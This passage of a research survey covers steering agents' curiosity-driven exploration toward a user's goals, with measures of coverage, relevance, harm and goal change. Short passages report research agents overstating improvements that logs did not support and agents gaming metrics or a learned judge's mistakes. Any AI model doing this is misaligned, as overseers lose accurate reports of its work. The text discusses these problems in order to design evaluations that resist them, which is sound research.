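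*Large Language Models Think Too Fast To Explore Effectively* (Pan, Xie and Wilson, 2025) found a similar correlation in Little Alchemy 2, a game of combining elements to make new ones. The choices of its 29,493 human players reflected both uncertainty and empowerment, which here meant how many further elements a combination was likely to lead to. Three of the four language models, all from 2024, gave empowerment almost no weight and found fewer elements than people. The fourth, o1, gave it more weight than people did and found 177 elements in 500 attempts, compared with 42 for people. That fits the idea that empowerment helps, but o1 also differed from the other models in many ways. To test whether empowerment helps, researchers would have to train otherwise identical agents with and without the empowerment reward, then compare what they discover, and in what order, with what people discover.

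### Interest as future compression

Herrmann and Schmidhuber (2026), in *Interestingness as an Inductive Heuristic for Future Compression Progress*, try to define interest without copying anyone's taste. They call something interesting to a learner if more work on it is likely to shorten the learner's description of everything it has recorded. For example, the kitchen robot might have stored a thousand drawer openings as long lists of positions. If it discovers that the drawer slides along a straight rail, it can replace the lists with one rule and a few short notes. Studying television static would never let the robot shorten its records in this way.

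Let x be the learner's existing knowledge followed by the new object, and let

Kʳ(x) = length of the shortest program that outputs x within r steps

As r grows, this length stays the same or drops. Each drop is a discovery, and the object's interest is the total drop still expected. Learning progress, by contrast, measures an improvement after the agent has spent the effort.

Such a forecast needs something to go on, and Herrmann and Schmidhuber prove that the best clue is how long ago the last drop occurred. Under two of their three assumptions about what data are typical, the chance of another drop is roughly

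2^(−stagnation length)

apart from correction terms, so three more units without progress cut it to about an eighth. Under the third assumption, which favours data that a computer can produce quickly, the theory predicts almost no further progress at all.

The units in this theory correspond to running times no real computer could reach, so the researchers also ran about 2.5 billion tiny programs on three simple kinds of computer, for up to 100,000 steps each. Recent progress again predicted further progress. Finding the shortest description is impractical for a real agent, so they suggest tracking how recently the agent made substantial progress. Most curricula use the size of the latest improvement instead. If the robot improved greatly at sorting cutlery last month and slightly at handling hinges this morning, hinges are the better choice under this theory.

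Herrmann and Schmidhuber accept that OMNI's approach works in practice but doubt that it will generalise. They argue that an artificial learner may learn nothing from something that would teach a person, and that a language model has no access to what it is about to learn. OMNI's test with synonyms supports their doubt, because GPT-3's judgements of what the agent still had to learn were wrong. But their definition, like the other curiosity signals, leaves out what the user wants.

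### Typical interest and one user's purpose

Almost nobody finds loading a dishwasher interesting, so even a judge that predicted average human interest perfectly could rank it below a cooking programme on television.

Lu, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap*, found such a gap when they asked 176 people and GPT-4o to invent ways to pass the time in a room full of household objects. Relaxation and household activities made up 32% of people's ideas but only 5% of GPT-4o's, even when the researchers gave the model a particular person's values and thinking style. GPT-4o more often suggested mental and artistic activities, such as music and writing. Other people still rated its ideas as more fun and more novel than the human ones. The participants were amusing themselves rather than planning chores, but the result shows that a judge can please raters without matching what a particular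 person would choose.

An average also hides disagreement between people. Most of the models in Mishra and colleagues' study failed to reproduce the spread of people's ratings, but a pool of four models matched it about as well as one half of the participants matched the other. Such a pool is useful for a product with many users, but even one that captured every opinion in the population wouldn't show which opinion the robot's owner holds.

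The judge's instructions should therefore name the purpose. "Would practising this help someone who wants the dishes cleared, now or in the coming months?" is a better question than "Is this interesting?" The judge's answers should be checked against those of the people who will live with the robot.

### Testing a judge before use

These steps combine precautions from several studies, and the numbers are suggestions:

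1. **Collect comparisons from the user.** Take 200 pairs of outcomes from the agent's own early exploration and ask the user which of each pair is more useful. Repeat 30 pairs a week later to find out how consistent the user is.
2. **Hold half of them back.** Use 100 pairs to improve the judge's instructions and the other 100 only for the final test. Present each pair to the judge in both orders. If it agrees with the user on 80 of the held-out pairs, the margin of error is about 8 percentage points either way.
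3. **Compare the result with two benchmarks.** One is the user's own consistency, since a judge can hardly be expected to do better. The other is a simple rule. In *People use fast and flat simulation to reason about new games* (2025), a few features from simulated play, such as a game's balance and length, predicted people's ratings of fun better than most language models did.
4. **Test rare but useful items separately.** Include stepping stones, such as gripping a fork by its edge, and dull necessities, such as cleaning the dishwasher's filter. Add some tempting distractions, such as the cooking programme.
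5. **Repeat the test as the agent learns.** Draw new pairs from places it has only recently reached, from outcomes the judge scores highest, and from tasks the judge has rejected.

Overall agreement can't replace the fourth step. In *Visual Interestingness Decoded* (2025), people and models agreed closely on which images were interesting, but both called almost all of them interesting, which nearly guaranteed close agreement. The opposite imbalance is more dangerous for exploration. If 20 of 1,000 possible tasks are useful, a judge that rejects everything is right 98% of the time.

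A judge that accepts all 30 useful items in a small test could still wrongly reject up to about 10% of useful items overall. Ruling out a miss rate above 1% takes about 300 useful items, more than most owners will want to label. Penalizing rejected tasks less is usually an easier way to limit the harm from these mistakes.

The fifth step is necessary because the agent's progress can make an earlier test out of date, as it did for Huang and colleagues' judge in Crafter. High-scoring outcomes need checking because an agent that earns reward from the judge will seek out the judge's mistakes. Rejected tasks need checking because the agent hardly practises them, so nothing else would show that one was useful. For the kitchen robot, the test is worth repeating when the robot first opens the dishwasher, when it moves to a new kitchen, and when its owner starts asking for different chores.

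## Measuring breadth and relevance together

Steering can fail even when the judge agrees with the user. The agent may ignore the judge, follow it so closely that it stops exploring, or visit the right places without learning to do anything there. An evaluation of steering therefore has to measure what the agent explored, what it can now do, and how well it performs when the user's goal changes.

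### What a single score leaves out

Suppose two kitchen robots both clear the table in 95% of attempts. One has also tried the upper rack, the drawers and the glasses, while the other knows only one route from the table to the lower rack. Both earn the same task reward, and the difference only appears when the owner asks for something new.

Ye, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Look Before You Leap*, found this kind of narrowness in agents based on language models. They gave each agent up to 100 steps to explore a text-based world without a task, and counted how many items it discovered from a list of checkpoints, such as places, objects and possible actions. Agents trained only to complete tasks often stopped early or kept returning to the same few things. *What Do LLM Agents Know About Their World?* (2026) suggests that this happens because training usually favours agents that finish a task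 in few interactions, which gives them little reason to look around.

Coverage misleads in the opposite direction. A robot that rearranges cutlery all day covers thousands of new states, none of which its owner needs. High coverage can even result from failure. The task in *IntentNav* (2026) was to find a named object in a simulated home. Human demonstrators saw only 60% of the reachable floor because they stopped once they had found the object. Robots that failed to find it could keep searching until they ran out of steps, so they saw more.

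Success often depends on whether the agent looked at the right things. *OpenGameEval* (2026) tested agents that edit video games and recorded whether they inspected the objects a task depended on before changing anything. Inspecting more of those objects was associated with a higher chance of success, by 9.8 percentage points on tasks involving only scripts and 13.4 points on tasks involving only the game scene. On the script tasks, this association remained after accounting for how much the agent explored overall. On the scene tasks, the analysis couldn't separate inspecting relevant objects from exploring more in general.

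### Coverage inside and outside the region

To measure both sides, divide everything the agent could reach into cells. Let X be the set of all cells, R the relevant ones, V the ones the agent has visited at least once, and N(s) the number of visits to cell s. The share of experience in the region of interest is

S = (sum of N(s) over R) / (sum of N(s) over X)

Coverage inside the region and coverage outside it are

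B_in = |V ∩ R| / |R|

B_out = |V \ R| / |X \ R|

where the bars count cells and V \ R means the visited cells that are not relevant. A robot that hovers over one plate has a high S and a low B_in. Morel and colleagues measured the share of results inside the user's region along with constrained and global diversity, which are close relatives of these measures. Their global count includes the region itself, however, so a gain inside can hide a loss outside. It is safer to report B_out separately.

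The choice of cells affects every result. If each arrangement of forty pieces of cutlery is a cell, the cutlery drawer has more cells than the rest of the kitchen. Nica, Shanbhogue and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Autonomous UI Exploration*, dealt with a similar problem when they measured how well agents explore GitLab, a website for software projects. They grouped all links to projects as one function, so an agent can't raise its score by opening project after project. They also counted the functions an agent had seen separately from the ones it had tried, a distinction that would also apply to a kitchen robot that has seen the dishwasher but not opened it.

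Counting cells treats one visit like a thousand. *Behavioral Exploration* (2025) gives a measure that depends on the number of visits:

cov = 1 / (sum over s of 1 / (N(s) + λ))

where λ is a small positive constant. With four cells, 100 visits and λ = 1, an even spread scores 6.5. If one cell gets 97 visits and the others get one each, the score is 0.66. Taking the sum over relevant cells only gives a version for the region of interest. The paper itself steers exploration toward the kinds of movement found in expert demonstrations, because covering every position of a robot's joints would be wasteful or impossible.

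Any measure of new discoveries also falls as the agent runs out of things to discover. An agent that has covered 900 of 1,000 cells would find a new one only 10% of the time if it picked cells at random. *LLM sequential decision making under uncertainty in biochemical domains* (2026) therefore reports novelty and coverage as the excess over random choice. By that standard, an agent that still finds new cells 30% of the time at this stage is exploring well.

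### Performance on tasks drawn afterwards

An agent can cover a cell and still be unable to use what it found there. In *ExplorationBench* (2026), AI systems explored an invented programming language whose manual was wrong in many places, then stated the rules they had found and attempted 70 new problems without access to the language. They solved only 73.4% of the problems for which they had stated every necessary rule correctly.

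The next measure is therefore performance on tasks that the agent didn't know about while it explored. Baldassarre and colleagues use it as the objective for open-ended robots. In the first phase, the robot explores freely. In the second, it receives goals drawn from a distribution τ, and its score is

J = average over goals g drawn from τ of [ average reward R(g) when the robot pursues g ]

*PAC Guarantees for Reinforcement Learning* (2026) explains why this is harder than ordinary learning. An agent with a known reward builds up coverage while pursuing it, but an agent without one has to build coverage deliberately, before anyone can tell it which experiences will matter.

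In the original objective, τ includes every goal that the environment allows. That suits an unsteered robot, but it penalises a steered one for skipping useless goals. Suppose a kitchen offers 20 possible goals, and the owner cares about the four that involve dishes. An unsteered robot succeeds 50% of the time on each goal. A steered robot succeeds 90% of the time on the dish goals and 30% of the time on the others. Averaged over all goals, the steered robot scores 0.42 and the unsteered one 0.50. Averaged over the owner's goals, the steered robot scores 0.90 and the unsteered one still scores 0.50. Both averages are worth reporting, because the average over all goals shows how much breadth the robot lost while improving at the owner's goals.

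### Performance after the goal changes

A third average shows how well the agent serves a user who changes their mind. Let J_new(k) be its performance on the new goals after k further steps of practice. The cost of the earlier steering is then

L(k) = J_new(k) for an unsteered agent − J_new(k) for the steered agent

At k = 0, L(k) compares what the agents can already do. Larger values of k show how quickly the steered agent catches up. A loss that disappears after an afternoon of practice may be acceptable if the agent gives months of better service. If L(k) stays large as k grows, the steered agent has probably lost the ability to explore, or never found the stepping stones it now needs.

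### Harm along the way

None of these measures counts broken glasses. The obvious addition is a rate,

H = forbidden steps / all steps

but a rate per step makes rare accidents vanish in a long run. One broken glass in a million steps gives H = 0.000001. It also makes inactivity look like caution. In some of the HaSD experiments, robots had a low safety cost because they barely went anywhere.

*Open-Endedness Bench* (Shi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) solved both problems in a different setting, the evaluation of AI agents that do research. Most of its scores divide the number of times an agent responded well by the number of opportunities it had. A score based on fewer than five opportunities doesn't count toward the agent's average. The cheating score is 1 / (1 + k), where k is the number of incidents, so a single incident halves the score however long the run was. This suggests reporting both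 the number of glasses the kitchen robot broke and the number it broke per hundred handled. A robot that has never touched a glass should get no score for handling glasses safely.

Measured safety also depends on when the counting starts. Hussonnois and colleagues compared the safety of finished skills, so their figures leave out the hazards that the agents entered while learning. This omission makes no practical difference in a simulation, but a robot in a real kitchen can break glasses while it learns to be careful.

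### A world with 1,000 cells

An invented example shows how these measures can give conflicting results. The world has 1,000 cells, 100 of them relevant to the user. Three agents explore it for the same number of steps. Later, the user's interest moves to 100 cells picked at random from the other 900. On average, an agent has already covered 100 × B_out of these new cells.

| Steering | Cells covered | Relevant cells covered | Other cells covered | Relevant share of covered cells | Expected coverage of the new target |
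|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 400 | 40 | 360 | 10% | 40 |
| Mild | 300 | 80 | 220 | 27% | 24 |
| Strong | 120 | 60 | 60 | 50% | 7 |

The unsteered agent has the highest total coverage, and the mildly steered agent has covered the most relevant cells. The strongly steered agent has the highest share of relevant cells among those it covered and, if it spent equal time in each, the highest share of experience in the relevant region. Strong steering can reduce relevant coverage because the route to some relevant cells leads through irrelevant ones, as when a robot has to grip forks before it can grip plates.

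Strong steering is a mistake here whatever the user does next, since mild steering gives better coverage of both the old target and the new one. The choice between mild steering and none depends on how likely the user is to change their mind. If that probability is q, the expected coverage of whatever the user wants is 40 cells without steering and

80(1 − q) + 24.4q

with mild steering. Mild steering is better as long as q is below 72%.

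A random new target is also a harsh test, because a user's new goals tend to be related to the old ones. An owner who stops asking for the dishes to be cleared is more likely to want the table set than the television retuned. If half of the new target came from the old region and half from elsewhere, the expected coverage would be 40 cells for the unsteered agent, 52 for the mildly steered one and 33 for the strongly steered one. A goal-change test should therefore include both related and unrelated new goals. It should include several of each, because chance alone would typically move the unsteered agent's coverage of a random target about 5 cells up or down.

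### Drawing the trade-off

A graph is easier to read than a table when there are more than a few settings. Coverage inside the region goes on the horizontal axis and coverage outside it on the vertical axis, with one point for each steering strength. The three agents above are at (0.40, 0.40), (0.80, 0.24) and (0.60, 0.07).

One setting dominates another if it is at least as good on both breadth and relevance and better on one. Mild steering dominates strong steering, so choosing strong steering over mild loses breadth, relevance or both and gains neither. The settings that nothing dominates form the Pareto front, which here consists of no steering and mild steering. Moving from no steering to mild steering trades some breadth for relevance, and the right choice depends on the user.

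Where the curve is nearly flat at the top, the user can get more relevance with almost no loss of breadth. Where it drops steeply, a little more steering greatly reduces breadth. If it bends back to the left, as it does between mild and strong steering, the agent has lost coverage of the region it was steered toward.

Hussonnois and colleagues drew such a graph for their round room, with the number of small squares the skills entered on one axis and the average true preference reward on the other. HaSD's points lay between those of LSD and SMERL, and a single α-HaSD agent could produce points along most of the front.

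They also summarised each set of points by its hypervolume, which in two dimensions is the area below and to the left of the front. In the example with 1,000 cells, the unsteered agent's rectangle has an area of 0.40 × 0.40 = 0.16. Mild steering adds 0.40 × 0.244 to the right of it, for a total of about 0.26, and strong steering adds nothing more. When the researchers reduced the amount of human feedback, the hypervolume of α-HaSD fell. Hypervolume is convenient for comparing methods, but it can't replace the graph because two very different curves can have the same area.

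Each point should be an average over several runs, with the spread shown. A front drawn through the best individual runs makes an unreliable method look good, because some of its runs will score well by luck.

### A test protocol

These steps test whether steering works and what it costs. The suggested numbers are starting points.

1. **Fix the measures and regions first.** Decide what counts as a cell, which cells are relevant and what the agent must never do. Take the measurements from logs of what happened, not from the agent's own account. When Shi and colleagues checked the improvements that research agents claimed against the logged results, only 16% to 29% were real.
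2. **Train two controls.** One explores without steering. The other receives only the task reward, or explores only inside the region. Without the first, nobody can tell how much breadth the steering cost. Without the second, nobody can tell whether curiosity contributed anything.
3. **Try several steering strengths.** Four are enough to show whether the curve bends back.
4. **Give every agent the same number of interactions.** Count any earlier exploration that supplied data to the judge, and report the judge's computing cost and the time people spent on feedback.
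5. **Repeat each condition at least five times** with different random seeds.
6. **Add a source of noise**, and if possible one that looks relevant, like a television showing a cooking programme.
7. **Use a deliberately wrong judge.** In one version, reverse a fifth of its answers at random. In another, give it a consistent blind spot, such as rejecting everything that involves wet plates. Agents may average out random mistakes but not a consistent one.
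8. **Change the goal.** After exploration, test the agent on the original goals, then on related and unrelated new ones, both immediately and after further practice.

The basic comparison covers two controls and four steering strengths with five seeds each, which takes 30 runs. Repeating it with noise takes another 30. The wrong-judge test applies only to the steered agents, so one version of it adds 20 runs, for a total of 80. The goal change needs no new agents because it comes at the end of each run. Eighty runs are manageable in a simulator, but would take nearly three months on a real robot if each took a day. It makes more sense to run the full protocol in simulation, then repeat only the controls and the most promising strength on the robot.

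Comparisons with equal step budgets need some care when several tasks use the same exploration. *Reward-free Pretraining for Reinforcement Learning via Occupancy Coverage Maximization* (2026) treats exploration steps as shared among all the tasks that reuse the exploration. In Keller and colleagues' Craftax experiment, 5 million steps of exploration saved about 2.6 million steps of practice on one task. Counted this way, the total savings would slightly exceed the exploration steps if a second task benefited as much.

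Evaluations need repeated runs because scores can vary widely between them. In *ExplorationBench*, Kimi K3 scored 79.0% in its best run on the programming language and 5.7% in its worst, with the same exploration budget. GPT-5.6 Sol's best of three runs beat Kimi K3's by 9 points, but its average was 41 points higher. More exploration didn't always improve scores. Six of the 30 runs on this language ended at least 3 points below an earlier score, so it is worth measuring performance during exploration as well as at the end.

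### What published studies test

Three of the studies that steer exploration toward a user's wishes measured something in addition to relevance. The table shows which parts of the protocol they cover.

| Test | Morel and colleagues | Hussonnois and colleagues | Cartoni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unsteered control | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Task-only control | Yes, starting only from results in the region | No, though SMERL comes close | No |
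| Several steering strengths | Yes | Yes | No |
| Runs per condition | 50 | 5 to 9 | 3, or 9 for one control |
| Tasks after exploration | No | Yes | Yes |
| Rate of harm | Not relevant | After training only | No |
| Added noise | No | No | No |
| Wrong judge | No | Fewer or noisier judgements | No |
| Change of goal | No | No | Partly |

Cartoni and colleagues came closest to testing a change of goal. Steering made their simulated arm somewhat worse at handling a cube unrelated to its purpose but hardly affected its ability to copy postures, which suggests that it kept its general skills. They didn't test how quickly the arm could learn to handle that cube once the user asked it to.

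Other researchers have run the missing tests separately. Hou and colleagues compared curiosity signals with and without noise, but without a relevance judge. Torne and colleagues made many of their judge's comparisons wrong, and Huang and colleagues built faulty judges on purpose. Gaven and colleagues replaced all of an agent's goals during training, although their method gave every goal the same importance. We therefore know something about each danger alone but very little about how they combine. For example, a wrong judge might do little harm to an agent that explores broadly but a lot to one that is already strongly steered.

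Benchmarks from 2025 and 2026 measure exploration more carefully than earlier ones, but few measure both breadth and relevance. Nica and colleagues' benchmark measures only breadth. It gives agents 2,000 steps and compares the functions they find with those that people found in an hour, regardless of whether the functions would be useful to anyone. The best agent reached 77% of the human figure when it could read the structure of the page and 59% when it had only screenshots.

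Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries*, test what agents learned instead of what they visited. Without a reward, an agent explores one of 43 small grid worlds, 17 of which have some randomness. It then must fill in hidden parts of a scene, notice when a rule changes, or reach a particular arrangement. The agent knows the type of test in advance but not the details. The rule-change test would be useful for a kitchen robot, because the kitchen can change as well as the owner's wishes.

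*ExplorationBench* has the best controls. It tested each system on the same problems after free exploration and in three control conditions, where the system received a fixed set of experiments, received the experiments from its own best run, or had the same number of turns without feedback. On the programming language, systems without feedback scored between 0.5% and 11%, compared with 89% for the best run with free exploration. Nine of the ten systems also did worse when given the experiments from their best run than when they had chosen those experiments as they went along. Another control gave systems the complete rules, which helps distinguish failing to discover the rules from failing to use them. But the benchmark has at least one problem for every altered rule, so it is little help in judging whether a system would waste time on rules nobody needs.

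Ye and colleagues come closest to measuring breadth and relevance together. They report the share of checkpoints an agent discovers and how useful its discoveries are. To measure usefulness, they compare how well a separate small model does a task with and without a summary the agent writes after exploring. They use the same small model for every explorer, so differences in the gain come from the exploration and the summary, not from skill at the task. The design could also test steering if researchers added a user's region of interest and moved that region halfway through.

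### When a measure becomes a target

Ye and colleagues also used checkpoint coverage as a training reward, alternating it with a reward for completing tasks. This improved both exploration and later task performance. But a high coverage score is weaker evidence of good exploration once an agent has trained on it, because the agent may have learned what usually appears on checkpoint lists instead of how to explore. Their separate test of task performance helps guard against this.

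An agent can game each measure in the set. It can raise its share of relevant experience by hovering over a plate, raise its coverage outside the region by touching everything once, and lower its rate of harm per step by adding harmless steps. Even a perfect score can be misleading, because maximising a common intrinsic reward can leave an agent with strictly less evidence about its world. Viteri and colleagues give an example with three states in which every policy that maximises the variety of visited states skips the one action that would reveal how the world works.

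*OpenGameEval* suggests a more specific reward, which the agent would earn only by inspecting the objects a task depends on before making changes. This removes the incentive to keep exploring after the work is finished just to earn more reward. However, someone has to list the right objects for each task, and the agent would have no reason to look at anything else.

Shi and colleagues designed their scores for agents that know how the scoring works. An agent that claims to have tested an idea gets credit only if the log contains the test and its result. Shi and colleagues also keep their four main scores separate, so an agent can't make up for cheating by running many experiments. The same rule suits a kitchen robot, since reaching ten new drawer positions shouldn't make up for breaking a glass.

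The most practical way to guard against an agent exploiting the measure is to keep some tests out of training. The designer can train on one set of relevant cells and measure coverage on another, draw the test goals only after exploration has ended, and replace those goals once they have influenced a design decision. If coverage keeps rising while performance on the test goals stays flat, the agent is only learning to raise its coverage score.
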